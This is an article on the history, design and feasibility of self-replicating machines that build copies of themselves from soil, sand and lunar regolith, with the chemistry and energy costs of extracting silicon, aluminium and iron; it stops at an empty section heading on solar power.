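# Self-replicating machines that feed on rock and sand: feasibility and limits on how fast they could spread

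## What these machines are and how the idea developed

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, is a machine (or a colony of machines) that builds working copies of itself. A replicator that feeds on rock and sand would dig up ordinary ground, separate it into metals, silicon and glass, shape these into parts and assemble the parts into more machines, using solar power. Each copy would make more copies, and the population would cover more land with each generation. Nobody has built such a machine. Since the 1950s, mathematicians, physicists and engineers have proposed several, mostly to produce solar power or machinery in quantities that would otherwise be unaffordable. Most of the proposals are for places not used for farming, such as the Moon, deserts and the open sea.

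A machine can easily copy itself if its surroundings supply enough of the parts. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the proceedings of a NASA summer study, describe a row of industrial robots, all but one of which lack only a fuse. The working robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which then works too. At the opposite extreme, they imagine a machine that could copy itself out of a hot gas of mixed atoms. They suggest measuring how much a replicator does by the length of the shortest program that can direct the copying. That comes to perhaps a million bits for a machine that assembles itself on a grid of ready-made cells, and at most about a trillion bits for a lunar factory that starts from soil. Both figures are rough, but the difference gives some idea of how much more a replicator must do without supplied parts.

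The early self-copying devices that people built only joined ready-made parts. In the late 1950s the geneticist Lionel Penrose cut wooden blocks of two shapes and shook them in a channel. Loose blocks never hooked together on their own, but once he added a hooked pair, blocks that struck it tipped into position and hooked up as further pairs. The chemist Homer Jacobson did something similar with a model railway, on which two coupled cars in a siding picked suitable cars out of the passing traffic and switched them into the next siding. *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) recounts both experiments, along with Jacobson's admission that the complexity of his models lay in their parts and hardly at all in how the parts came together.

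A machine that consumed living matter could in principle burn some of it as fuel, because plants, animals and microbes contain concentrated carbon and stored chemical energy. Rock and sand provide no such fuel. Most of their metals and silicon are bound to oxygen, and a replicator must bring in energy from elsewhere to separate them. The American researcher Robert Freitas, an editor of the NASA volume, later coined the word ecophagy for the conversion of the living environment into replicators. The desert and lunar designs do not need living things as raw material, although a colony that covered a desert would still bury whatever lived there.

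The seed of a self-replicating system is the first set of machines, which people build elsewhere and deliver. All later copies descend from it. Closure is the share of its own needs that a replicator meets without outside supply. Engineers calculate it separately for materials, parts, energy and instructions, and full closure means 100%. Anything the replicator needs but cannot make, such as a computer chip, is an imported part, also called a "vitamin" in the literature.

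Replication time is the time one replicator needs to finish one copy of itself, and doubling time is the time in which the total mass or number of replicators doubles. The two are equal only if every machine begins its next copy as soon as it finishes the last and none breaks down. Breakdowns slow the population's growth. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, point out that a population grows faster if each finished section of a new machine starts working before the rest is complete.

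In the simple case, a mass M that doubles every T years grows to M × 2^(t/T) after t years. A seed of 100 tonnes with a doubling time of one year becomes 200 tonnes after one year, 400 after two and about 100,000 after ten. After twenty years it is 100 × 2^20 tonnes, or about 100 million, half of it added in the last year. A factory that made 100 tonnes of machinery a year but never copied itself would have produced 2,000 tonnes in the same twenty years.

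### Von Neumann's scheme

In the late 1940s, the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann took up the question of whether a machine can make another machine as complicated as itself. Experience with machine tools suggests that it cannot. A lathe is more complicated than the things it turns, and a machine that builds another seems to need a full description of the other plus the equipment to act on that description. Building a copy of itself seems even harder, because the description is part of the machine and would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end. Von Neumann's 1949 lectures appeared after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

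His answer has four components. A constructor reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from parts in its surroundings. The description is a chain of simple elements, much like a punched tape, which encodes the building steps in order. A copier duplicates any such chain without acting on what it encodes. A controller switches the constructor and the copier on and off in the right order. Copying then goes as follows:

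1. The controller starts the copier, which duplicates the description.
2. The controller starts the constructor, which reads one copy and builds a new constructor, a new copier and a new controller.
3. The controller attaches an unread copy of the description to the new machine and cuts the two loose together.

The machine therefore uses the description both as instructions to follow and as an object to copy, which stops the endless regress. The description has to cover the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not itself, because the copier supplies the new machine's description and can duplicate any chain equally well. Von Neumann also addressed the suspicion that his argument was circular. He first specified the three devices, none of which can reproduce alone, so that they would work for any machine. He then chose the three devices together as the machine to build.

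In the 1949 version, the copier turns one description into two, and the constructor uses up one of them. The new machine takes the remaining copy, so the old machine cannot reproduce again. The book's editor, Arthur Burks, noted that making a third copy solves this problem.

Biologists later found much the same arrangement in living cells. Freitas and Merkle compare the constructor to the ribosomes (the cell's protein builders) and the copier to the enzyme that duplicates DNA. The DNA is the description, which the cell both reads and copies. They add that the comparison is incomplete because cells have further complexities.

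Von Neumann allowed the description to include one more machine, of any kind, which the constructor builds along with the rest. A practical replicator would be built for the sake of this extra product, such as surplus solar panels. He also noticed that a random error in the part of the description covering the extra product would pass to later generations, whereas an error in the part covering the copying machinery would usually leave the next machine unable to reproduce.

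His constructor can build any machine from a given stock of part types. Barry McMullin, whom Freitas and Merkle cite, argues that this is more than a machine needs if it only has to copy itself. He also warns that a "universal" constructor is not automatically one of the machines it can build, so a designer has to check.

Von Neumann's scheme explains the logic of self-replication but leaves most of the engineering unsolved. His machine floats among an unlimited supply of finished parts: girders, "muscles" that contract on a signal, organs that weld and cut, and a few switching elements. He put off the question of fuel and energy. He told his audience that by taking the parts as given, he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and possibly the more important half. Designs for machines that feed on rock and sand are attempts to deal with that half.

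### From the stock room to the desert and the Moon

The first such attempt came from the American mathematician Edward Moore, who thought that nobody would ever build von Neumann's machine because it would be useful only as a demonstration. *Artificial Living Plants* (Moore, 1956) describes a machine meant to earn money, which would get its materials from the seashore instead of a stock room. It would take nitrogen and oxygen from the air, magnesium, sodium and chlorine from sea water, and silicon and perhaps iron and aluminium from the beach. It would turn these into wires, gears, pipes and tanks, and people would harvest the grown machines for their magnesium as they harvest cotton. Moore expected chemistry to be the hardest part, possibly beyond the technology of his day. He advised designers to keep the list of materials short, even if that made the processes inefficient, and to judge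 every choice by its effect on the doubling time. He thought a doubling time of six months or a year would make the machine a great success, while one as long as that of money at compound interest would make it a poor investment. He also thought international controls would be necessary, because if each machine made one copy a year, a single machine would have more than a billion descendants after 30 years.

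A year later the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse asked what the simplest workshop, or seed, would be from which a complete industrial plant could grow. Taylor and Dorin describe his "technical germ-cell", a set of machine tools diverse enough to make every tool in the set. Zuse imagined that each workshop might build a slightly smaller one, down to a microscopic seed, but he acknowledged that different physical principles apply at different sizes and left that problem to future research.

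In a 1970 lecture, which Freitas and Merkle quote at length, the physicist Freeman Dyson used replicators for thought experiments. In one, a small rocket carries a replicator to Enceladus, an icy moon of Saturn, as a way to bring water and warmth to Mars. The replicator multiplies there and builds miniature craft that sail on the pressure of sunlight, each carrying a block of ice to Mars. The other concerns why so little of the world's power comes from sunlight, which is free and abundant. Dyson blamed the capital cost of the equipment and proposed a rock-eating machine for the desert that would build copies of itself mainly from silicon and aluminium, draw moisture from dry air and deliver electricity. He supposed that the descendants of one machine could supply a hundred times the power output of the United States at the time. These thought experiments are not designs. Dyson (1977) valued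 thought experiments in physics as a way to expose contradictions in a theory, but an idea without contradictions can still be impossible to build.

NASA became interested in self-replicating machines because of cost. In 1979 one of its advisory groups considered how to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon from a first delivery of 100 tonnes of machinery. Freitas and Merkle report that the group found an ordinary factory would need 6,000 years and a self-copying one less than 20. The ordinary factory would make about 167 tonnes a year. A self-copying factory that started at that rate and doubled every year would make about 170,000 tonnes a year after ten years. It could then make the million tonnes in another six years, or sixteen in all. This result depends on the assumption that a factory of that size can copy itself in about a year.

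In 1979 Robert Frosch, then head of NASA, said publicly that the technology already existed and that about a decade of development would be enough. At his urging, four participants in the agency's 1980 summer study formed a team to examine whether machines could carry out every function needed to copy themselves, using lunar soil as the raw material and processes that were known or foreseeable. Freitas and Merkle describe the team's proposed programme, which would progress from supplied parts to raw ground. Robots would first assemble robots from large finished units such as circuit cards and limb sections, then from single chips, motors and gears, and finally build the machines that make those components. NASA's next leadership declined to fund the programme, so the agency never tested Frosch's estimate.

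In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler asked what would become possible if machines could place individual molecules. His "assemblers" would be small enough to work like the machinery inside a cell, and some could build copies of themselves. The book also made the danger of uncontrolled copying widely known.

Klaus Lackner, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Christopher Wendt, a particle physicist at the University of Wisconsin, returned to full-sized machines. According to Bass, in *Robot, Build Thyself*, a magazine account of their work, they began in 1992 with a climate problem. Carbon dioxide can be turned into solid carbonate rock, but the machinery to do this on a useful scale would be too expensive to buy, so they asked whether it could make itself. Their 1995 paper, *Exponential Growth of Large Self-Reproducing Machine Systems*, proposed a colony of robots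 that spreads across a desert. They looked for a bottleneck or law of nature that would rule the colony out and found none. This result is limited because they did not produce detailed designs. Freitas and Merkle observe that the two physicists listed the elements in desert soil but not the elements that the robots, furnaces, sensors and chip plant would need.

In a 2000 paper on the limits to ecophagy, Freitas examined the case that most alarmed Drexler's readers: how fast microscopic replicators could consume the living world, and what would limit them, including waste heat. Four years later he and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle published a survey, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* covers the designs and experiments of the preceding half-century and remains the fullest guide to them. It is also more critical of several early proposals than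 the original publications were.

### NASA's lunar seed factory

The best-known design in the 1980 study is a factory that starts as a disc 120 metres across, with a mass of 100 tonnes and a power supply of 1.7 megawatts. According to Freitas and Merkle, the team chose 100 tonnes because it was about the cargo of four Apollo-type landers, which NASA could plausibly deliver, because many of the subsystems seemed to scale badly below that size, and because earlier studies and public speeches had used the same figure. The team assumed a replication time of one year on similar grounds and did not derive it from the speed of the machines.

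The raw material is regolith, the loose layer of dust, sand and broken rock that covers the Moon. Mining robots, which resemble front loaders, strip it from a ring-shaped pit around the factory and carry it to hoppers at the edge. Two identical halves of the factory process it in parallel. In each half, a chemical sector separates the regolith into minerals and extracts the elements. A fabrication sector casts and machines these into metal and basalt parts, draws wire and makes electronic components. An assembly sector stores the parts in a warehouse, fits them together, inspects the results and sends them out on mobile robots for repairs or as new machinery at the rim.

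The mining robots use the leftover slag to fill in the inner edge of the pit. Five paving robots can melt the graded surface with concentrated sunlight and cast it into basalt slabs, so the factory expands over its own waste. A canopy of solar cells, three or four metres up on light supports, covers the whole floor and expands with it. The mobile robots use radio beacons around the site to find their position. A central computer at the hub, partly underground for protection against radiation, controls a hierarchy of smaller computers.

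The robots would spend the first year on set-up, assembling a small temporary solar array, paving the platform, moving the computer to the middle and raising the canopy. The lunar factory could then grow to its best size, build further factories for other sites, or stop expanding and make goods. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who presented the design, distinguish growth, in which a machine adds to its own mass, from replication, in which it makes a complete second machine.

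Earlier studies of lunar industry had assumed that local sources would supply 90 to 96% of the materials. The 1980 team aimed to supply 100% of the materials, energy and parts locally, including computer chips. It did not require all instructions to be produced locally, and operators on Earth could control much of the work remotely. The team met its goal for materials in theory, in part by designing the system to work without many of the rarer elements.

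### The desert colony of auxons

Lackner and Wendt called their robots auxons, from the Greek word for "grow". The colony has the same job as the lunar factory, but instead of separate districts for chemistry, fabrication and assembly, it repeats the same mixture of equipment across the whole site. According to Freitas and Merkle, the mobile robots are 10 to 30 centimetres in size, with about one for every 10 square metres, and each works for several growth cycles. They run only on ceramic tracks 10 centimetres across, which carry their electricity and form a raised grid with squares one metre on a side. Kilns 8 metres long and half a metre wide stand among the tracks and make new track. The grid contains about 2 metres of track per square metre of ground, or some 20 metres per robot, so track must make up a good part of what the colony builds.

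Bass describes robots with specialised jobs. Diggers scrape an inch of dirt off the desert, and carriers take it to very hot electric ovens that break it down into its more common elements. Producers shape these into machine parts and solar panels, which assemblers put in place. Lackner wanted the machines to be simple and cheap enough that losing one would not matter. He and Wendt also rejected the central computer of the NASA design. Each robot, or auxon, would sense its immediate surroundings and respond by reflex, for instance by working faster or slower, while people watched from outside and occasionally reprogrammed some of the robots.

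At one auxon per 10 square metres, a colony of a million square kilometres, one of the sizes for which the two physicists estimated an output, would contain a hundred billion robots. The colony would start at roughly the size of a football field. Bass writes that a colony which doubled every six months could grow from that size to cover North America in ten years, but ten years allows only twenty doublings, which would bring it to between 5,000 and 6,000 square kilometres. Covering the continent would take about 32 doublings, or sixteen years. At three months per doubling, the fast end of the range claimed for the auxons, it would take eight years.

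### Nanoreplicators

A nanoreplicator would be about the size of a bacterium or smaller. It would take molecules from its surroundings and bond them directly into the new structure, so making a part and assembling it would be almost the same operation. It would have no counterpart to the lunar factory's mine, casting shop or warehouse. It also would not have to carry the instructions for building itself. In the broadcast architecture, one arrangement that Freitas and Merkle mention, the instructions come from outside, much as operators on Earth might steer the lunar factory.

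Moore had already given a reason to build small machines. The energy needed to make a machine rises with its mass, while the sunlight it catches rises only with its area, so a small or very thin machine can collect enough energy to copy itself sooner. He noted that algae on a pond double in less than a week, while a sequoia may need centuries. The drawback is that a small machine starts with very little mass. A machine one micrometre on a side, with the density of water, has a mass of about a million-millionth of a gram. It would have to double about 66 times before its descendants weighed as much as the 100 tonnes with which the lunar factory begins.

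## Turning rock and sand into metals, silicon and glass

### What an inch of dirt contains

By weight, the Earth's crust is 46.6% oxygen, 27.7% silicon and 8.1% aluminium, according to *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). Iron is next at about 5%, the figure Bass gives for ordinary dirt, followed by calcium, sodium, potassium and magnesium at 2 to 4% each. These eight elements make up about 98% of the crust, and all the others, including carbon, copper and sulfur, make up the rest.

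Lackner and Wendt's digging robots would scrape off about an inch, or 2.5 centimetres. Under one square metre, that is 25 litres of soil, which weighs about 40 kilograms. Soil with the composition of the average crust would contain these amounts:

| Element | Share by weight | Amount in 40 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 46.6% | 18.6 kg |
| Silicon | 27.7% | 11.1 kg |
| Aluminium | 8.1% | 3.3 kg |
| Iron | about 5% | 2 kg |
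| Titanium | 0.44% | 180 g |
| Hydrogen | 0.14% | 56 g |
| Phosphorus | 0.12% | 47 g |
| Sulfur | 0.052% | 21 g |
| Carbon | 0.032% | 13 g |
| Fluorine | 0.030% | 12 g |
| Copper | about 0.006% | 2.4 g |
| Nitrogen | 0.0046% | 1.8 g |

The copper share is a rounded textbook average. Apart from iron, the other shares are Freitas's.

The aluminium in that square metre would make about 1.2 kilometres of wire one square millimetre in cross-section, while the copper would make only 27 centimetres. Aluminium conducts only about 60% as well as copper of the same thickness, but thicker wire makes up for this, so a replicator that feeds on dirt would almost certainly use aluminium to carry its electricity.

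Carbon is scarce in rock, but on Earth a replicator can also take it from the air. Freitas puts the carbon in the whole atmosphere at about 520 billion tonnes. That averages roughly a kilogram above each square metre of the planet, about 80 times the amount in the inch of dirt below, and the wind replaces what a machine removes. Air is also mostly nitrogen, so it can supply both elements, whereas a lunar factory has neither supply.

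Clean quartz sand is 47% silicon and 53% oxygen by mass, so a machine fed only quartz could make glass and silicon for solar cells, but no wire, steel or motors. Mixed desert dirt also contains feldspar and clay, which supply aluminium, sodium, potassium and calcium, and the iron oxides that colour it red or brown. The silicon industry prefers the purest quartz it can find, because any other element in the feed may contaminate the silicon. A replicator that needs those other elements has to use the dirtier feed and do more purification itself.

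Deserts also differ in their minerals. Bass imagines the colony at the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The white dunes there are gypsum, a calcium sulfate with almost no silicon, aluminium or iron, so the auxons would have to be placed on other ground nearby.

### Heating dirt with silicon and carbon

Glass and ceramics can keep the oxygen bound to the silicon and metals in dirt, so making them mostly involves sorting, melting and shaping. Making wires, steel parts and solar cells also requires removing the oxygen to get the metal or silicon itself.

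One way is to offer the oxygen something it binds to more strongly. Silicon binds oxygen more strongly than iron does, and can therefore take it from iron oxide. Carbon is an unusual case because its oxide, carbon monoxide, is a gas. The hotter the furnace, the more the reaction favours producing gas, until carbon can take oxygen even from silicon and aluminium. Chemists call this carbothermic reduction. Lackner and Wendt built their process on it, and Bass describes the main steps:

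1. Dirt and silicon go into a furnace. The silicon takes the oxygen from the oxides of iron, sodium, potassium and magnesium. The metals leave as liquid or gas, and the silicon becomes silicon dioxide.
2. Carbon takes the oxygen from the silicon dioxide, which leaves silicon and carbon monoxide. Carbon also frees the aluminium, which requires the highest temperatures.
3. Hydrogen reacts with the carbon monoxide to give carbon and water.
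4. Electricity splits the water into hydrogen and oxygen.

For the silicon, the reactions are:

- SiO₂ + 2C → Si + 2CO
- 2CO + 2H₂ → 2C + 2H₂O
- 2H₂O → 2H₂ + O₂

The carbon, hydrogen, water and carbon monoxide cancel out, so the net reaction splits quartz into silicon and oxygen (SiO₂ → Si + O₂). After a first charge of silicon and carbon, the process supplies its own reagents. Freitas and Merkle say this shows a limited form of closure. The process separates the ten most common elements in desert topsoil, and every chemical it uses is made of those same ten elements.

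The cycle works only if it loses very little carbon and hydrogen. For each kilogram of silicon produced, about 0.86 kilograms of carbon and 0.14 kilograms of hydrogen pass through the loop. To free all the silicon under one square metre, the plant would circulate about 1.6 kilograms of hydrogen, while the soil there would contain 56 grams if its hydrogen content matched the crustal average. If more than about 3.5% of the hydrogen escaped on each pass, the soil could not replace it, and the colony would need water from elsewhere.

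Hydrogen diffuses quickly through hot materials, and Lackner and Wendt, as quoted by Freitas and Merkle, concede that the potential for leakage at 1800 °C is "very high". Hydrogen that escapes into air could explode.

A replicator also has to make its own furnace linings, and parts of the process run at up to 2300 °C. Aluminium oxide, one of the most common linings and easy to make from dirt, melts at about 2070 °C. Magnesium oxide has a much higher melting point but reacts with hot carbon. Graphite withstands the heat but can react with the charge, and both silicon and aluminium form carbides in contact with hot carbon.

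Industry has used or tested most of these reactions separately. According to *Revolutionizing Silicon Production in Space and on Earth* (2024), an investor presentation by Maana Electric, a Luxembourg company with a rival process, all silicon today is made from quartz and carbon in electric arc furnaces at about 1800 to 1900 °C. The Reynolds Metals Company built a pilot plant that used carbon to make aluminium. Bass reports that the plant worked but cost too much to run. Manufacturers have also, at various times, extracted iron, magnesium and calcium by heating ores with carbon. Lackner commented that industry had experimented with all of these ideas but had never combined them in one system.

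This record is only limited support for a replicator, because the silicon furnaces take high-purity quartz, use coke, charcoal or wood chips as the carbon, and release carbon gases. A replicator would have to run the same reaction on silica recovered from dirt, capture the gas, cool it and turn it back into carbon. Phosphorus, titanium and other minor elements would enter with every load and would build up in the loop unless the plant removed them.

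### Dissolving it in acid

The design for NASA's lunar factory uses a cooler method. Freitas and Zachary describe a plant that first sorts lunar soil into minerals, using an electric field to separate the grains in a liquid, and then treats them with hydrofluoric acid, one of the few acids that dissolve silicate rock. They give no reactions, but the basic chemistry is well known. With quartz the reaction is SiO₂ + 4HF → SiF₄ + 2H₂O. The silicon leaves as SiF₄ gas, while aluminium, iron and the other metals form fluorides, which the plant can separate because they have different solubilities and boiling points.

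The acid separates the elements but doesn't produce any metal. The oxygen has gone into water, and each metal is now bound to fluorine. The plant still has to free the metal, using either an electric current or a more reactive metal such as sodium, and turn the fluorine back into acid for the next batch.

Freitas and Merkle write that other designers preferred this method to the carbothermic one because it runs at lower temperatures, leaves fewer impurities, needs less insulation and produces much less waste heat.

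Its weakness is the supply of fluorine. Dissolving a kilogram of average rock completely takes roughly a kilogram of fluorine, and the same rock contains about 0.3 grams. The plant would therefore have to recover all but about one part in 3,500 on every pass to maintain its stock. A replicator must lose even less, because it also has to fill the tanks of its copy. Lackner and Wendt avoided fluorine for this reason. They even rejected cryolite, the fluoride mineral that aluminium smelters use to halve the melting temperature of aluminium oxide.

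Hydrofluoric acid also attacks glass and most ceramics, the easiest container materials to make from dirt. Chemical plants handle it in special plastics and nickel alloys. The equipment is also hard to shrink. Freitas and Zachary cite an estimate that the smallest practical acid-leach plant is about 1,000 kilograms, and their factory has two of 1,250 kilograms each. Together, these are a small part of a 100-tonne seed, but a plant that size would be impossible in a colony where every machine is the size of a suitcase.

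### Passing a current through molten rock

Electricity can also remove the oxygen directly. In molten oxide electrolysis, a plant melts the soil and passes a current through the liquid. Metal collects at one electrode and oxygen bubbles off at the other.

Each oxide needs a different minimum voltage to split it, so an operator who raises the voltage in stages can draw off iron first, then silicon, then aluminium. At room temperature the minimum would be about 1.3 volts for iron oxide, 2.2 for silicon dioxide and 2.7 for aluminium oxide. All three are lower in a hot melt, but the order is the same. Calcium oxide is among the hardest to split and largely stays in the melt.

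The American rocket company Blue Origin describes a working reactor of this kind in its announcement *Blue Alchemist Technology Powers Our Lunar Future* (2023). It feeds the reactor simulated lunar soil and extracts iron, silicon and aluminium, in that order, moving the molten material at temperatures above 1600 °C.

The process is attractive for a replicator because it uses no reagents. It takes in soil and electricity and produces metals, oxygen and slag, so the replicator doesn't have to conserve a supply of carbon, hydrogen or fluorine.

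This process avoids the reagent problem but wears out its equipment. Molten rock dissolves many of the ceramics that might contain it, and the electrode that releases oxygen must not burn away in hot, nearly pure oxygen. Chemists have used iridium electrodes in the laboratory, but iridium is one of the rarest metals in the crust. If an electrode slowly dissolves and the replicator cannot make another, replacements must be imported. As iron and silicon leave the melt, the remaining mixture becomes harder to melt, so the operator must either stop early and discard some of the aluminium or run the reactor hotter. Blue Origin says its reactor geometry and materials will allow sustained operation on the Moon, but it does not name the materials or say how long they last.

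Maana Electric uses a bath of molten salt instead of molten rock, which generally allows electrolysis at lower temperatures, but the plant has to separate the salt from the product and return it to the bath. The company does not name the salt in the 2024 presentation. Many candidates contain chlorine or fluorine, both scarce in rock, so a replicator that used such a salt would again depend on very good recycling.

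### The energy cost of a kilogram

Splitting a given oxide into the element and oxygen gas takes the same minimum amount of work with all these methods, and chemists can calculate it from measured properties of the substances. The minimum per kilogram is about 30 megajoules (MJ) for silicon from quartz (a little over 8 kilowatt-hours), 29 MJ for aluminium and 6.6 MJ for iron. No future method can use less if it starts from the same oxides and releases the oxygen as gas.

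The best plants already make iron and aluminium with about twice the theoretical minimum energy, so better chemistry could cut the energy needed for these two metals by about half at most. Decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. Getting closer to the minimum usually takes more equipment, such as extra stages to recover heat. This is a poor trade for a replicator, which has to build the extra equipment too.

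Extracting all the silicon, aluminium and iron from the 40 kilograms of dirt under one square metre would take at least 445 MJ, or about 900 MJ if the process used twice the minimum. Silicon accounts for three-quarters of this, but a colony does not need to extract it all. Glass, bricks and ceramic track can keep their oxygen, and the minimum energy for making them is close to zero. In practice, making them takes heat, roughly 2 MJ to bring a kilogram of rock to 1600 °C, and a plant can recover part of that. If the colony extracted all the aluminium and iron but only one kilogram of the silicon, the minimum would fall to about 140 MJ. Designs that use ceramics wherever possible, as Lackner and Wendt's does with its tracks, therefore save a great deal of energy.

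The choice of method can raise the minimum energy needed. In the carbothermic cycle, making a kilogram of iron uses up about 0.38 kilograms of silicon. Restoring that silicon takes at least 11 MJ, compared with the minimum of 6.6 MJ for the iron alone. The extra energy is released as heat in the furnace, where some of it is useful.

With copper, crushing and grinding the rock takes far more energy than the chemistry. Most copper ore is a sulfide, and turning it into metal and sulfuric acid releases energy overall, but miners process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. In ordinary dirt, a tonne of copper is spread through nearly 17,000 tonnes, about 80 times as much.

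This would be prohibitive if a replicator dug and melted dirt only for its copper. Getting the copper takes much less extra work if the replicator is already melting the dirt for aluminium and iron, because the copper is then a by-product. The copper must still be separated from the iron, however. Copper oxide gives up its oxygen more easily than iron oxide, so the 2.4 grams of copper from one square metre would tend to end up dissolved in the 2 kilograms of iron. Steel recyclers face the same problem and have no cheap way to remove the copper.

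### When one scarce element sets the pace

Freitas and Zachary measure the burden of scarce elements with an extraction ratio, the mass of soil a factory must process for each kilogram of product. For element n it is

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

where Oₙ is the element's share of the finished product, Iₙ its share of the soil and Eₙ the fraction that the plant manages to extract. They set the extracted fraction at 0.93 for every element. With that value and the crustal shares above, a machine that is 20% aluminium has a ratio of 2.7 for aluminium. If the same machine is 1% copper, the ratio for copper is about 180. A plant that takes all its elements from the same batch of soil in sequence needs only enough for the worst case, so the ratio for the whole machine is 180. A plant that used a fresh batch for each element would have to add the ratios together.

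They calculated the ratio for three possible compositions of the lunar factory, assuming it was fed soil from the Moon's dark plains. Their own estimate, with 18 elements, gave a ratio of 45. A 28-element mixture based on the non-fuel minerals Americans consumed in 1968 gave 1,631. An 84-element list drawn from American industrial consumption in the 1970s gave 2,984.

For a 100-tonne factory that copies itself in a year, a ratio of 45 means processing 4,500 tonnes of soil, or about 12 tonnes a day. A ratio of 2,984 means about 300,000 tonnes, or more than 800 tonnes a day. Digging the smaller amount from an area the size of the seed factory would remove a layer about 25 centimetres deep. The larger amount would require digging more than 16 metres down, but the loose soil on the dark plains is typically only a few metres thick.

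Most of the digging is needed to supply the last few per cent of the factory's materials. In all three cases the factory could supply more than 90% of its own materials, by mass, at a ratio between 2 and 14. Freitas and Zachary concluded that importing the remaining 5 to 10% might often be cheaper, and that a designer who wants full closure should match the machine closely to the soil. Lackner and Wendt took the second approach, arguing that a colony using only common elements would not have to process much more dirt than it built into machines.

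The calculation is probably too favourable to the factory. Recovering 93% of the aluminium in a batch of soil is a reasonable hope, but it is much harder to recover 93% of an element present at a few parts per million in a melt made up mostly of other elements. At 10% recovery, the ratio for that element would be more than nine times higher.

In his 2000 paper, Freitas used the same comparison to set out a rule for copying speed. A replicator whose diet exactly matches its own composition copies itself in a baseline time. If its diet is short of an element, copying takes longer in proportion to the shortage of the scarcest one. He applied the rule to published designs for nanoreplicator parts, comparing each element's share of the parts with its share of living matter or the crust, whichever was higher.

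| Element | Share of the parts | Best natural source | Copying takes longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 4–53% | 27.7% (crust) | 1–2 |
| Carbon | 20–58% | 22.9% (living matter) | 1–3 |
| Phosphorus | 0–9% | 0.71% (living matter) | up to 13 |
| Nitrogen | 4–25% | 1.3% (living matter) | 3–19 |
| Fluorine | 0–0.8% | 0.03% (crust) | up to 26 |
| Sulfur | 4–8% | 0.20% (living matter) | 19–41 |

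Sulfur is the scarcest element relative to need and could slow copying by a factor of up to 41. Freitas expected that better designs could avoid most of the trouble with phosphorus, nitrogen and fluorine.

Freitas's figures assume that living matter is available. On bare rock, the factor for carbon would rise from between 1 and 3 to between 600 and 1,800 because the crust contains so little carbon, and the factor for sulfur would reach about 150. Air would ease the shortage of carbon and nitrogen but not of sulfur. A nanoreplicator that fed on rock would do better with a different building material. Freitas mentions sapphire, which is crystalline aluminium oxide. Aluminium makes up 8.1% of the crust, compared with about one part in ten million of the human body.

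The rule holds only when gathering the scarce element is the slowest step, as it is for a microscopic machine that waits for sulfur atoms to arrive. Freitas compares such a machine with plankton in the open ocean, where a lack of iron limits growth. A factory with diggers can respond to a shortage by building more diggers and larger furnaces. This takes more machinery and energy, but it slows replication only because each copy is bigger and needs more resources to build.

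### Equipment that runs on simulated soil and sand

Blue Origin has made the strongest claim so far. In its 2023 announcement, the company says it has been making solar cells and power-transmission wire from simulated lunar soil since 2021. It reports purifying silicon to more than 99.999%, using only sunlight and the silicon from its own reactor. It also says it makes the cells, including the cover glass that protects them on the Moon, using only the reactor's products. The company expects the glass to extend the cells' life from days to more than a decade.

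If the claim is right, it matters for the desert designs as well as the lunar ones. Purifying silicon on Earth usually takes large quantities of toxic and explosive chemicals, which a replicator would have to make and recycle. A method that used only heat would eliminate that task, which is one of the hardest a replicator would face.

The announcement gives no figures for yield, cell efficiency or daily output, all of which affect how fast a replicator could grow. If the process recovers only half the silicon in the soil, the colony has to melt twice as much soil as it would with full recovery. A cell that converts 5% of sunlight into electricity takes four times as long as a 20% cell to generate the energy used to make it. A few working cells would prove that the chemistry is possible, but the process that made them could still be far too slow or wasteful to support a growing colony.

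Later documents describe progress but don't give these numbers. Blue Origin's *10-Year Lunar Architecture (LunA-10) Capability Study Summary* (2024), written for a study by DARPA, the American military research agency, says the company has demonstrated each stage on ground units, from melting the soil to fabricating solar arrays. Its next announcement, *Blue Alchemist Hits Major Milestone Toward Permanent and Sustainable Lunar Infrastructure*, carried by SatNews on 10 September 2025, reported that the system had passed its critical design review, the point at which engineers judge a detailed design ready to build and test. The company planned an autonomous demonstration in a simulated lunar environment for 2026 and does not appear to have announced a result yet.

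That demonstration would be a more useful test than the earlier ones, which showed each stage separately and so left open whether the output of one is pure and steady enough to feed the next without a technician in between. The company employs more than 65 specialists on this work, in 60,000 square feet of laboratory space. It says desert sand could also be used to make solar cells on Earth, but offers no results from sand. It has claimed only to make cells, wire and glass from soil, so the reactor, pumps and deposition equipment would still have to be built from ordinary industrial parts.

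Maana Electric's technology is closer to the desert proposals, and the company is much smaller, with 25 employees in late 2024. In the presentation, it claimed to have produced silicon more than 99.9% pure from mine tailings, the ground-up rock that mines discard, and to have tested the process successfully on iron, aluminium and titanium. The company says on its product page, *Green Silicon*, that common desert sand also works. Silicon at 99.9% purity may contain up to a gram of impurities per kilogram, a hundred times the limit Blue Origin gives for efficient solar cells, so it would need further purification.

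Maana aimed to produce only 30 kilograms of silicon a day by the third quarter of 2025, and it is unclear whether it met that target. The top inch of less than three square metres of desert contains that much silicon.

Maana Electric's *TerraBox* advertises the company's other product, a portable factory that can make a solar panel every six minutes, up to 35 megawatts of panels a year. The two numbers are consistent if the factory never stops and each panel is rated at about 400 watts. Modern panels contain around 2 grams of silicon per watt, so the factory would use about 70 tonnes of silicon a year, compared with the 11 tonnes a year that the silicon process would make at its target rate.

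Maana has not claimed that the two already work together. The factory runs on consumables that the company supplies and automatically reorders. Maana has described a version that makes panels from local resources alone as its "ultimate goal", and it says its technology makes it possible to produce panels from impure sand. The cell design may be an obstacle to using only local resources. According to the Luxembourg Space Agency's directory entry *Maana Electric*, the company is developing heterojunction cells, which combine two forms of silicon. These cells normally have silver contacts and a transparent film containing indium, and ordinary sand contains almost no silver or indium.

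## Powering the growth with sunlight

### Why rock is not a fuel

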